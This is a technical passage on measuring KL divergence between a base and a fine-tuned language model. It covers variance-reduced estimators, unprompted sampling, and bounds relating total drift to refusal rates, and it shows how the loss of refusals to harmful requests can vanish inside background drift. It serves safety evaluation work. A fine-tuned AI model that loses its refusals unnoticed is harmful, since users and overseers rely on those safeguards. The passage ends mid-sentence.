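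The estimator is unbiased because each opening appears in texts sampled from P with the same probability that weights it in the chain rule. The estimate is also never negative, since it is a sum of exact KL divergences, which are never negative.

If the first token decides between refusing and complying, the estimator gives exactly 2.84 nats from a single response, even if that response is one of the 2% that comply.

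### What it costs

Computing the exact divergence takes little extra arithmetic. To score a token, each model already multiplies a vector of d numbers by a matrix with a column for every vocabulary item. The exact divergence adds one more sum over the vocabulary, which takes roughly 1/d as much work as that multiplication, and d is usually in the thousands. Amini and colleagues conclude that the total running time grows at the same rate as for the plain estimate.

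Memory can be a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and 32-bit numbers, one distribution takes about 1 megabyte. Storing both models' distributions for a thousand-token response takes about 2 gigabytes, while k1 needs only two numbers per token. Someone who only wants a measurement can calculate the divergence at each position and then discard the distributions, but training generally has to keep them to compute the gradient. The method also can't be used with a service that returns only the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens.

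*EMA Policy Gradient* describes a compromise that needs much less memory. The estimator calculates the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens, then draws one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary and adds that token's log-ratio multiplied by the total probability of the rest. The estimate is unbiased for any k. Leaving out the rest, as in the truncated divergence that Nikolić and colleagues use for compressed models, introduces a bias. In the running example with k = 1, the truncated sum is 2.92 instead of 2.84. But the bias may matter little in training. With k = 32, a model that learned to answer questions with a search engine had an average accuracy of 42.2% without the extra token and 42.3% with it.

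### Does it always reduce the variance?

Amini and colleagues claim that the Rao-Blackwell estimator never has a higher variance than the plain one. This is true for the term at a single position. The term's variance is the sum of two parts, the variance of its average given the opening and the average of its variance given the opening. Rao-Blackwellization keeps the first part and removes the second, which can't be negative.

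But the estimate is a sum of such terms, so its variance also depends on how they are correlated. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, state that the claimed guarantee does not hold in general and give a counterexample. Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell, two of the three people who wrote the earlier paper, also worked on this one. The original proof seems to go wrong where it replaces separately drawn texts, one for each position, with a single text, because this ignores the correlations between positions.

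For example, suppose P always refuses a request, half the time with "I refuse" and half the time with "Sorry, no". Q starts with "I" 20% of the time and always continues with "refuse". It starts with "Sorry" 80% of the time, but only a quarter of those responses continue with "no", and the rest apologize for the delay and comply. Each refusal therefore has a probability of 0.5 under P and 0.2 under Q. Every text sampled from P has a log-ratio of ln 2.5, about 0.92, so the plain estimate is always exact.

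The Rao-Blackwell estimate varies from text to text, though its average is still 0.92 nats. The next-token divergence at the first position is 0.22 nats. After "I" the models agree, so the total for "I refuse" is 0.22. After "Sorry" the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39, so the total for "Sorry, no" is 1.61. In the plain log-ratio, the high value for "no" offsets the low value for "Sorry". Rao-Blackwellization averages over the first token's log-ratio but does not account for how that token affects the divergence at later positions.

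Re and colleagues give the exact condition. If A is the plain estimate and B the Rao-Blackwell one, B's variance is no higher than A's when

Cov(A, A − B) ≥ ½ Var(A − B),

and otherwise it is higher. They also restore the guarantee by using A − B as a control variate, since both estimates are unbiased and their difference averages zero. The combined estimate is A − α(A − B), and with the best α its variance is never higher than that of A. In the example, the best α is zero, which leaves the plain estimate. People have to estimate α from samples, and the paper does so by cross-fitting, in which the samples used to choose α are different from the ones it is applied to.

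### How the estimators perform on real models

In practice, Rao-Blackwellization does usually help. In their film-review experiment with GPT-2, Amini and colleagues compared the plain average with other estimators calculated from the same continuations. These are the results for the average over all prompts, where M is the number of continuations per prompt:

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation, M = 1 | Standard deviation, M = 10 |
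|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (k1) | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 on whole texts | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Control variate with fitted λ | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwell | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

For the same precision, the Rao-Blackwell estimator needs about half as many samples as the plain average (k1), while k3 needs about 250 times as many as k1. The k3 estimates were particularly erratic for neutral and negative prompts. Fitting λ on 1,000 samples avoided this loss of precision but gave no visible improvement over k1, because the log-ratio and r are almost uncorrelated when the divergence is this large.

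The k3 mean of 6.28 looks like a bias, although k3 is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability in calculating r, but the samples may simply have missed the texts that matter most. The average k3 is 0.48 below the average k1, so r must have averaged about 0.52 in their samples instead of the expected one. The texts in this experiment come from the fine-tuned model, so r is the original model's probability divided by the fine-tuned model's. An average of 0.52 suggests that nearly half of the original model's probability is on continuations that the fine-tuned model almost never writes. Many of these are probably negative reviews, which the paper identifies as the source of the extreme ratios.

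Under the normal approximation, at 6.76 nats, half of the average of r comes from texts that turn up about once in 8,500 draws, but there were only 4,000 draws per prompt. Most prompts would then give estimates that are too low, and a few would give estimates that are far too high. An average over enough repetitions would be correct, but 4,000 continuations per prompt were apparently too few.

Re and colleagues tested a more general form of the Rao-Blackwell method on several pairs of models, estimating seven losses and divergences, including KL. The method had lower variance than the plain average in every configuration. In the best case, the plain average would need 17 times as many samples to match it. So the counterexample disproves the guarantee but gives little reason to doubt the method in practice.

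Their general form also shows that an estimator would have zero variance if, for each opening, it used the log-ratio so far plus the expected log-ratio of everything still to come. Nobody can calculate that expected value exactly. The Rao-Blackwell estimator leaves it out, which is why it fails in the "Sorry, no" example.

For other quantities, Re and colleagues trained a predictor of this missing part, and the gains were less impressive. For the probabilities of rare outputs, using this predictor reduced the variance of an importance-sampling estimate by a median of 12%. That was still equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations, because estimating these probabilities takes so many samples. For counts of short word sequences, where the next-token probabilities directly give the next word's likelihood, the median reduction was about 99%. A harmful request in an unprompted text is more like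 a rare output, and averaging over the next token can't make up for requests that never appear in the sampled texts.

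## Samples drawn without a prompt

Bansal and Sanghavi estimate the divergence over whole texts using samples generated from only a start-of-text token. They call these samples context-free synthetic data. Anyone with the model's weights can generate them, even if the developers never released their training data.

Bansal and Sanghavi wanted to prevent forgetting, which is the loss of older skills when developers fine-tune a model for a new task. They weren't trying to detect changes in a model.

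### From a penalty to a training loss

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average of −ln Q(y|x) over examples that pair a prompt x with a desired answer y. Bansal and Sanghavi add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = average of −ln Q(y|x) over the new examples + λ × KL(P||Q),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. By definition,

KL(P||Q) = average of ln P(x) − average of ln Q(x), both over texts x drawn from P.

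P doesn't change during training, so the first average is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. The remaining term, the average of −ln Q(x), is the ordinary pretraining loss on texts sampled from P. The method is to generate these texts from the start token, mix them into the fine-tuning data, and train on all their tokens. P doesn't have to be in memory during training.

The gradient of this penalty is also unbiased, because the texts come from P, which stays fixed, rather than from Q, as they do in reinforcement learning.

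Measuring the divergence requires the average of −ln P(x) as well as the average of −ln Q(x), because the divergence is the difference between them. When −ln Q(x) averages 1,503 nats, the divergence is 3 nats if −ln P(x) averages 1,500, and zero if it also averages 1,503. The texts therefore have to be scored under both models, as in the plain estimate.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss and compares it with a version that uses P's full next-token distribution at each position, which is the Rao-Blackwell estimator used as a penalty. On texts sampled from P, the two versions have the same average gradient, but the gradient is noisier with only the sampled tokens.

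### The two experiments

In their first experiment, Bansal and Sanghavi used OLMo-1B, a small model with no chat training and little mathematical ability. They fine-tuned it on MetaMathQA, a set of about 400,000 school mathematics problems with solutions, and measured the improvement on GSM8K, a benchmark of similar problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged its scores on a group of commonsense tests and three general benchmarks.

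| Training | Earlier tasks, average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| With context-free texts | 28.24 | 29.34 |
| With the model's own answers to the MetaMathQA questions | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| With pretraining data | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 28.18 | 20.17 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 27.28 | 28.43 |

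The context-free texts prevented about four fifths of the forgetting with almost no loss of the new skill. But the average score of 28.24 is the best result from four amounts of synthetic text. With as many synthetic texts as fine-tuning examples, the average was 27.38 and the GSM8K score was 26.00, which is no better overall than the penalty on the weights. Bansal and Sanghavi tuned the competing methods too, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the lead is small. Most of the forgetting was on one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score fell from 25.56 to 11.49 with plain fine-tuning and to only 23.19 with context-free texts. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the original model scored 24.36%, no better than guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

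Surprisingly, the model's own texts worked better than its actual pretraining data. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that the pretraining data is too noisy. A result from Marek and colleagues suggests another explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on Verilog, a hardware description language. Penalizing the full next-token divergence almost eliminated forgetting, whether the texts came from the model itself or from another model's pretraining data. But training on that other data with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning did. The ordinary loss is lowest when Q equals the distribution the texts were sampled from, so it pulls Q towards P only when the texts come from P.

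The second experiment used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned it on MedReason, a set of 32,682 medical questions with reasoning steps.

| Benchmark | Original | Plain fine-tuning | With context-free texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, average | 41.60 | 48.13 | 52.48 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45.00 | 35.83 | 51.67 |
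| MATH500 | 84.00 | 81.80 | 84.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 46.62 | 47.09 | 49.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 48.99 | 43.43 | 44.44 |

The AIME score is based on only 120 answers, four for each of 30 problems. Its standard error is therefore at least 4.5 points, and the apparent improvement over the original model could be chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the method recovered only about 1 of the 5.6 points lost. Averaging the two models' weights, with 30% from the original, is much simpler and came close, scoring 52.65 on the medical questions and 49.17 on AIME.

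Bansal and Sanghavi also measured self-correction by counting the word "Wait". It appeared 4.89 times per response in the original model, 2.37 times in the plainly fine-tuned model, and 4.22 times in the model trained with context-free texts. This is the closest either experiment comes to testing whether a behaviour survives. But R1-Distill often writes "Wait" in its unprompted texts, so the penalty applied to this behaviour directly. Neither experiment tested refusals, and all the benchmarks measure capabilities.

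The experiments also tested the samples only as a training penalty. A penalty can protect behaviours that never appear in the samples, because it limits how far the weights move and the same weights produce many behaviours. Measuring the divergence does not constrain the weights, so samples without a harmful request can work well in training and still be useless for detecting lost refusals.

### "Approximately unbiased"

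Bansal and Sanghavi describe their estimate of the divergence as approximately unbiased. It would be exactly unbiased if they had drawn the texts from P itself, but they used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards up to 5% of the probability at every position. If it discards 2% on average, a 512-token text drawn from P has only about a 1 in 31,000 chance of containing none of the discarded tokens, so the generated texts are all more conventional than most texts drawn from P. Rare contexts may well start with an unlikely word, and top-p sampling is most likely to exclude those that do.

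They varied the temperature but not top-p. At temperatures between 0.6 and 1.2, the average on earlier tasks stayed between 26.89 and 27.40. These temperatures produce very different distributions, so training with the penalty evidently doesn't need unbiased samples, and the good results are no evidence that the estimate is unbiased. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) samples even further from the model's own distribution, generating 300 texts per task at a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.9. A measurement can avoid this bias by sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p.

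It is hard to decide what "without a prompt" should mean, because even after a start token, what the model generates depends on what followed that token in training. In their smaller models, Marek and colleagues began every training text with a marker specific to its dataset and used the same marker to generate texts, because a generic start token wouldn't indicate which dataset to imitate. OLMo-1B has a natural starting point because it was trained only to continue documents, but a chat model has at least two plausible ones.

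### Start token or chat template

Chat models receive conversations in a template whose special tokens mark where the user's message and the model's response begin. Developers who fine-tune on conversations usually train only on the responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to answer questions rather than predict them, so the software sets the loss to zero on everything outside the responses. Marek and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may not be able to write user messages at all.

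The estimate is still unbiased, because the model gives every possible user message a probability, and messages drawn from those probabilities are valid samples. But the probabilities may be very different from how often users write those messages. A change in them may also not matter in practice, because nobody uses the model to write user messages. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the probabilities by 0.1 nats per token. A 50-token message then contributes 5 nats to the divergence, more than the 2.84 nats from losing nearly all refusals of harmful requests.

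Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only its start token, without the template. The model wrote text that resembles pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The masked loss may be the reason, since a model never trained to predict the template's first marker would keep starting documents as it learned to in pretraining. R1-Distill is less consistent. In one of Bansal and Sanghavi's examples, it starts with what looks like a library note about a book and soon writes "Wait, let me".

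Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, generated 256,000 texts from 16 chat models without a template, starting from short neutral phrases such as "Actually,". In 6.8% of the texts, the model got stuck repeating a phrase, and almost all of these texts ran to the token limit. Discarding them would bias a drift measurement, as dropping unfinished responses does. One DeepSeek text took the form of a data file in which a "human" asks a mathematics question and "gpt" answers it. Conversations can therefore appear without a template, but a model that refuses a user's harmful request may not write a refusal into a transcript like this one.

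Sampling can also start from an empty chat template. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct models the template up to the place where the user's message would begin, and each model wrote a message itself. The researchers then added the markers that open a response, and the model answered its own message. According to the paper, this works even for models whose developers masked the loss on user messages, perhaps because the models still retain something of those messages.

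In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning data is public. They generated a million texts from the opening of the template and matched each one to the most similar of the 939,000 examples in the model's supervised fine-tuning data. Many of the texts were near copies, including a multiple-choice problem that differed from the original mainly in its wrong answers. The empty template therefore seems to reproduce the conversations that developers chose for training, which may be quite unlike the ones users start. Sometimes the text isn't even a plausible user message. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, filled the user's turn with a passage beginning "Okay, so I need to figure out", which reads like a model's reasoning.

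The template also changes what a model writes in response to the same words. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect or a currency.

Samples from the start token and samples from the template estimate different divergences, and both estimates can be unbiased. The template is better for refusals, because any harmful request the model generates from it appears in the format in which the model learned to refuse.

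### How often a harmful request appears

The usefulness of unprompted samples for detecting lost refusals depends on e, the share of them that contain a harmful request. The most direct figures come from Xu and colleagues, who used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies unsafe content, to check 3 million conversations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version. They conclude that less than 1% of each set is potentially harmful. Their appendix gives the share for each category, and the totals below are sums of these, assuming that no conversation counts twice:

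| Category | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| All unsafe categories | 0.873% | 0.653% |
| Specialized advice | 0.636% | 0.446% |
| Everything except specialized advice | 0.237% | 0.207% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.073% | 0.049% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038% | 0.014% |
| Violent crimes | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Most of the total is specialized advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions that a chat model would often answer. The categories for crimes, weapons, hate and self-harm add up to 0.118% for the smaller model and 0.071% for the larger one. So the running example's made-up figure of 1 in 1,000 is about right for these two models, if the classifier counted the requests.

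The true share of harmful requests could be several times higher than the table suggests, because the classifier may have judged only the responses. Xu and colleagues write about both harmful queries and unsafe responses, without specifying which the classifier judged. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reproduces the default instructions for Llama Guard 2, which ask for an assessment of only the last response. If Xu and colleagues used these instructions, the classifier counted a harmful request followed by a refusal as safe. With a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, unsafe responses in 0.1% of conversations could then mean harmful requests in 5% of them. The responses also came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so a model that usually refuses a request would probably have refused it every time.

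Most of these messages also weren't sampled from the models' unaltered distributions. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25 and top-p values from 0.99 to 1. Only a tenth of the smaller model's messages and three tenths of the larger model's were sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The safety figures combine all the settings, so they don't show whether the unaltered distribution contains more or fewer harmful requests.

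The share of harmful requests may be very different for other models. Kwon and Zou didn't count harmful requests, but the topics they did count varied widely between models. Religious content made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of those from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. More than half of the GPT-OSS texts were about programming or mathematics. The opening phrase also affected the topics, and phrases such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. In a chat template, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues used one to make a model write mainly mathematics questions, and a template like that would presumably produce even fewer harmful requests.

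How often a model writes about a topic is also weak evidence of how well it handles that topic. Less than 0.2% of the GPT-OSS texts were about law, but Kwon and Zou note that these models don't necessarily do worse than others on legal benchmarks. Similarly, a model that almost never writes a harmful request may still refuse nearly every one it receives.

None of these figures measures how often real users make harmful requests. Developers choose the training conversations and may include many harmful requests to teach refusal, or very few. Some users deliberately look for requests that the model will wrongly accept. A model could therefore receive harmful requests every day and still generate hardly any in a million unprompted samples.

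## How much a lost rare behaviour adds to the total divergence

If 1 in 1,000 unprompted samples contains a harmful request, the loss of refusals affects only that one sample. The chain rule gives the exact amount this loss adds to KL(P||Q).

### Splitting the total

Treat each sample as a user message followed by a response, and divide the messages into rare contexts, which here are harmful requests, and ordinary ones. The context rule then gives

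KL(P||Q) = KL over contexts
+ (1 − e) × average conditional KL in ordinary contexts
+ e × average conditional KL in rare contexts,

where both averages are over contexts drawn from P. In the running example the conditional KL in rare contexts is 2.84 nats and e is 0.001, so the lost refusals add about 0.0028 nats.

The rest of the total is background drift, which can easily be thousands of times larger than the lost behaviour's contribution. In the earlier example, a shift in the probabilities of 50-token user messages contributed 5 nats. If fine-tuning also shifts ordinary 300-token responses by 0.01 nats per token, they contribute about 3 more. The total is then 8.003 nats if the model has lost the refusals and 8.000 if it has kept them.

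A more complete loss hardly changes this, because the log-ratio grows slowly. If Q refused only one harmful request in a million instead of one in twenty, the conditional KL would be 13.4 nats, which adds 0.013 to the total. The share e matters more. If e were 0.118%, as in the smaller Llama-3-Instruct model's conversations, the lost refusals would add 0.0034 nats. If it were 5%, which those figures don't rule out, they would add 0.14 nats, 50 times as much as in the running example but still small compared with 8 nats.

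Averaging per token makes all of these numbers smaller. If the whole difference is in the token that decides between refusing and complying, 1,000 samples of 350 tokens contain one position with a divergence of 2.84 nats and about 350,000 with none. The lost refusals then add 0.000008 nats per token. The order of averaging also matters, because refusals are short. If a harmful request and its refusal total only 70 tokens, averaging within each text first and then across texts gives 0.00004 nats for the same two models, five times as much.

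### Behaviours that are rare within responses

The trigger for a behaviour can appear partway through the response instead of in the user's message. Suppose a coding model asks for confirmation before it deletes files. The user's request may look ordinary, and the need to ask arises only after the model has started working on it.

The same algebra works if each text is cut at the first point that calls for the behaviour. Texts that never reach such a point stay whole. The total is then the divergence between the two models' distributions over these cut texts, plus e times the average divergence between their continuations after the cut, where e is the share of texts that reach one. If 1 in 5,000 responses reaches a deletion, and P asks first 90% of the time but Q only 30%, the conditional KL is

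0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79 nats,

and the contribution to the total is 0.00016 nats. This version also covers documents generated from a start token, where a harmful request may turn up in the middle of a transcript.

Some behaviours have no recognizable trigger and appear in a small fraction of responses. If P does something in 1 response in 1,000 and Q in 1 in 20,000, grouping responses by whether they contain the behaviour gives a divergence of 0.002 nats. But a rare behaviour can contribute a lot if Q makes it extremely improbable. The loss of Welsh in the earlier example affects only 1% of responses but adds 3 nats, because a whole response in Welsh contains many tokens that are improbable under Q. A refusal may contain only one such token, if Q continues it normally once it has begun.

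### From the total to the refusal rate

The calculation so far derives the total KL from a known conditional KL. Someone who measures drift instead starts with the total and wants to know what it rules out.

The answer relies on the data-processing inequality, which means that grouping outcomes can't increase the KL divergence. For example, suppose P answers a harmful request with a bare refusal 49% of the time, with a refusal and a helpline number 49% of the time, and with compliance 2% of the time. For Q, the figures are 4%, 1% and 95%. The divergence over the three outcomes is 3.06 nats. Merging the two kinds of refusal reduces it to 2.84 nats, because it removes the difference in how often each model's refusals include the number. The inequality follows from the earlier rule for texts sorted into groups, since the term for differences within groups is never negative.

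Any rule can define the groups, including a classifier that makes mistakes, as long as the same rule applies to both models. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) also covers scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of how fully a response refuses. The proof turns the score into a yes-or-no outcome by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is below the score. The chance of "yes" is then the average score, and the ordinary inequality applies.

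Let p and q be the refusal rates of P and Q on harmful requests, and write the refuse-or-comply divergence as

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Every term in the split of KL(P||Q) is at least zero, so e times the average conditional KL in rare contexts is at most the total. For each harmful request, grouping responses into refusals and compliance can only lower the conditional KL. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that averaging the refusal rates over many requests, with any weights, lowers it further or leaves it unchanged. Therefore

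kl(p, q) ≤ KL(P||Q) / e.

The total alone can't give a tighter bound on kl(p, q), because the two sides of the bound are equal if Q differs from P only in how often it refuses, and by the same amount for every harmful request.

The bound is looser if the loss is uneven. Suppose Q still refuses 98% of the time for half of the harmful requests, but only 5% for the others. Its average refusal rate is 51.5%, and the conditional KL is 1.42 nats. On its own, a conditional KL of 1.42 nats implies only that Q refuses at least 21% of the time on average, which is correct but far below the actual rate.

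The rates p and q also refer to the harmful requests that P generates, in the proportions it generates them. If users send different requests, such as ones disguised as fiction, the bound doesn't cover them.

### What different totals exclude

With e = 0.001 and a refusal rate of 98% for P, the bound gives these minimum refusal rates for Q. The last column uses Pinsker's inequality, a weaker bound explained below.

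| True KL(P\|\|Q), in nats | KL(P\|\|Q)/e | Lowest possible refusal rate of Q | Lowest rate according to Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | practically 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.003% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 85% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 97% | 27% |

A total divergence of 2 nats rules out only refusal rates below about 10^−886, so it rules out nothing of practical interest. It is about 700 times what the loss of refusals would add, even though it may seem small for a text of several hundred tokens and is less than a third of what Amini and colleagues measured for their film-review model.

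A true total below 0.0028 nats rules out the loss in the running example, because if Q refused 5% or less of harmful requests, that alone would bring the total to at least 0.0028. This check needs no harmful prompts, but it doesn't show that refusals are intact. Guaranteeing a refusal rate of even 85% requires a total below 0.0001 nats. The bound also applies to the true total, not to an estimate from a finite sample. Few modified models are likely to have a total below even 0.0028 nats, which is an average of 0.000008 per token over a 350-token text.

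Using the bound also requires knowing e. If harmful requests appear in 1 in 100 samples, a total below 0.028 nats rules out the loss. If they appear in 1 in a million, the total has to be below 0.0000028 nats. A developer who overestimates e will set this threshold too high and could wrongly rule out the loss.

### Why Pinsker's inequality is much weaker

Pinsker's inequality is probably the best-known link between KL divergence and changes in behaviour. It limits how much the probability of any event A can differ between two distributions:

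|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( KL(P||Q) / 2 ).

An unprompted sample contains a harmful request and a refusal with probability 0.00098 under P and, if Q writes harmful requests equally often, 0.00005 under Q. The difference is 0.00093, so by Pinsker's inequality the total divergence must be at least 2 × 0.00093², or about 0.0000017 nats. The true minimum is 0.0028 nats, more than 1,600 times as large. At a total of 0.00001 nats, Pinsker's inequality therefore cannot rule out the loss of refusals, although the table shows that Q must still refuse at least 95% of the time.

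Pinsker's inequality is so weak here because it uses only the absolute difference between the probabilities. A change from 0.00098 to 0.00005 is tiny in absolute terms, but it makes the event about 20 times less likely, and the KL divergence depends on that ratio. The minimum given by the inequality is therefore proportional to e², while the actual contribution is proportional to e.

*Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) gives a sharper inequality for such cases. If an event becomes less likely under Q, the divergence is at least the squared difference divided by twice the event's probability under P. This gives 0.00093² / (2 × 0.00098) ≈ 0.00044 nats, about 250 times Pinsker's figure but only a sixth of the true minimum. The same paper proves that P(A) is less than 2(Q(A) + KL(P||Q)). At a total of 0.0001 nats, Q must therefore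 refuse at least 39% of harmful requests, compared with the 85% in the table. Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee here.

Applying Pinsker's inequality only within the harmful requests removes most of its weakness. The refusal rate there falls by 0.93, so the conditional KL is at least 2 × 0.93² ≈ 1.73 nats and the total is at least 0.0017 nats. Treating the rare contexts separately therefore improves the bound much more than choosing a different inequality does.

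### A theorem about forgetting

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use Pinsker's inequality to connect drift with forgetting. TMS is a fine-tuning method that trains a model partly on answers from its own earlier checkpoints, so that it moves less far from the original. One of their theorems has the title "Forgetting is controlled by KL drift". It applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a response refuses. In the present notation,

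|change in average score| ≤ average, over evaluation prompts c, of √( 2 KL( Q(r | c) || P(r | c) ) ).

The proof considers one prompt at a time. The change in the expected score is the sum, over all responses, of each response's score times the change in its probability. Because no score exceeds 1, the change is at most the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is twice the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, and averaging over the prompts completes the proof. A corollary moves the average inside the square root, which loosens the bound but requires only the average KL.

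The constant in the corollary is twice as large as it needs to be. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) proves that the difference in an expected score between 0 and 1 is at most the total variation distance, not twice that distance. Probabilities sum to one, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and the expected score can change by at most one of these totals, not their sum. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, the average KL has to be below 0.005 nats with the corollary's constant, but only below 0.02 nats with the better one.

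Neither version of the theorem can be used to detect the loss of refusals in the running example, even when every prompt is harmful. KL(Q||P) is then 3.52 nats, which gives an upper bound of 2.65 on the change in refusal rate, or 1.33 with the better constant. Both bounds are uninformative because no rate can change by more than 1. The refuse-or-comply divergence is more informative. Since P refuses 98% of harmful prompts, a conditional KL(Q||P) of 3.52 nats implies that Q refuses at least 5% of them, which is its actual rate.

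The more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the prompts in the KL average come from the same distribution as the prompts in the score. Amini and colleagues note that researchers usually report the KL for tasks such as dialogue as an average over a collection of prompts. If those prompts are the earlier recipe questions, the average is zero. The theorem then guarantees that scores on recipes haven't changed, but it guarantees nothing about refusals.

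Khan and colleagues describe their measurement in two ways. In the main text, they measure KL on "new-task prompts" and compare it with forgetting on separate benchmarks, but their appendix refers to evaluation prompts. If they used the new-task prompts, the theorem doesn't apply to the comparison, and the strong relationship they report between drift and forgetting is purely an experimental finding. Even if the theorem did apply, it couldn't fully explain the relationship. It implies that a model with little drift forgets little, but a model can also drift a long way in style without losing points on a benchmark.

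Including a few harmful requests among the prompts satisfies the premise but doesn't help much. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the models agree on the rest, the average KL(Q||P) is 0.0035 nats. Under the corollary, the average score could then change by up to 8.4 percentage points. Losing refusals completely would change it by less than 0.1 percentage points, since the other 999 scores stay the same.

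The same argument applies to unprompted samples, where the models write the contexts too, if each whole text counts as 1 when it contains a harmful request and a refusal. With the theorem's constant, the total divergence would have to be below 0.0000004 nats to rule out the loss of refusals. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the harmful requests that the models write themselves.

### When P almost never complies

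The theorem uses KL(Q||P), while drift measurements on P's texts estimate KL(P||Q). The two are fairly similar in the running example, but they differ greatly if P almost never complies with harmful requests. If Q refuses 5% of the time, the conditional KLs are:

| P complies with | KL(P\|\|Q) | KL(Q\|\|P) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of requests | 2.84 | 3.52 |
| 0.01% | 2.99 | 8.55 |
| 0.0001% | 3.00 | 12.93 |

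KL(P||Q) can't rise above ln(1/0.05), about 3.00, because it averages over P's responses, which are nearly all refusals, and Q still refuses 5% of the time. KL(Q||P) has no upper limit because it averages over Q's responses, which are mostly compliant, and the log-ratios of compliant responses grow without limit as P's compliance rate approaches zero.

KL(P||Q) is normally the natural choice for finding lost behaviours. But every lost refusal is also a new compliant response, and KL(Q||P) is more sensitive to those. Suppose P complies with one harmful request in a million and Q with one in a hundred. Despite this 10,000-fold increase, the conditional KL(P||Q) is only 0.010 nats, while KL(Q||P) is 0.082 nats.

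A small KL(Q||P) therefore rules out more. The main inequality that Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive, a version of a classic result called Fano's inequality, gives

Q's compliance rate ≤ ( conditional KL(Q||P) + ln 2 ) / ln( 1 / P's compliance rate ).

If P complies with one request in a million and the conditional KL(Q||P) is 2 nats, Q complies with at most 19% of the requests. If the conditional KL(P||Q) were 2 nats instead, Q could comply with up to 86%.

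For unprompted samples, reversing the direction also changes the weight on each context, so KL(Q||P) weights harmful requests by how often Q writes them rather than how often P does. If fine-tuning on recipes cuts harmful requests from 1 in 1,000 samples to 1 in 100,000, the lost refusals add only 0.00004 nats to KL(Q||P). They still add 0.0028 nats to KL(P||Q), but the harmless shift in topic away from such requests adds more, at least 0.0036 nats.

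## How many samples it takes to notice the loss

When 1 in 1,000 unprompted samples contains a harmful request, the loss of refusals adds about 0.0028 nats to the total divergence. Whether anyone would notice the loss depends on how many samples they draw and how much else has changed in the model.

### False alarms, misses and power

A test for lost refusals can raise a false alarm when the refusals are intact, or it can miss a real loss. Lowering the threshold for raising the alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and then calculate the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. A test with 80% power misses one in five real losses of that size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the power to find out whether an evaluation can test the hypothesis.

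Tests that look for any kind of change can have good power with few samples. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had language models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. Their test compares how many tokens match in continuations from the same model with how many match in continuations from different models. With about 250 continuations from each model and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of the models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text). But compression and watermarking can affect any continuation, whereas the loss of refusals affects only 1 unprompted sample in 1,000.

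### If nothing else has changed

Suppose P and Q agree exactly except in how they respond to harmful requests. Every sample without a harmful request then has a log-ratio of zero. A sample with a harmful request has a log-ratio of 2.98 if P refuses and −3.86 if P complies. A single harmful request is therefore enough to reveal the change, and there are no false alarms if the scoring is exact.

The chance that m independent samples contain at least one harmful request is

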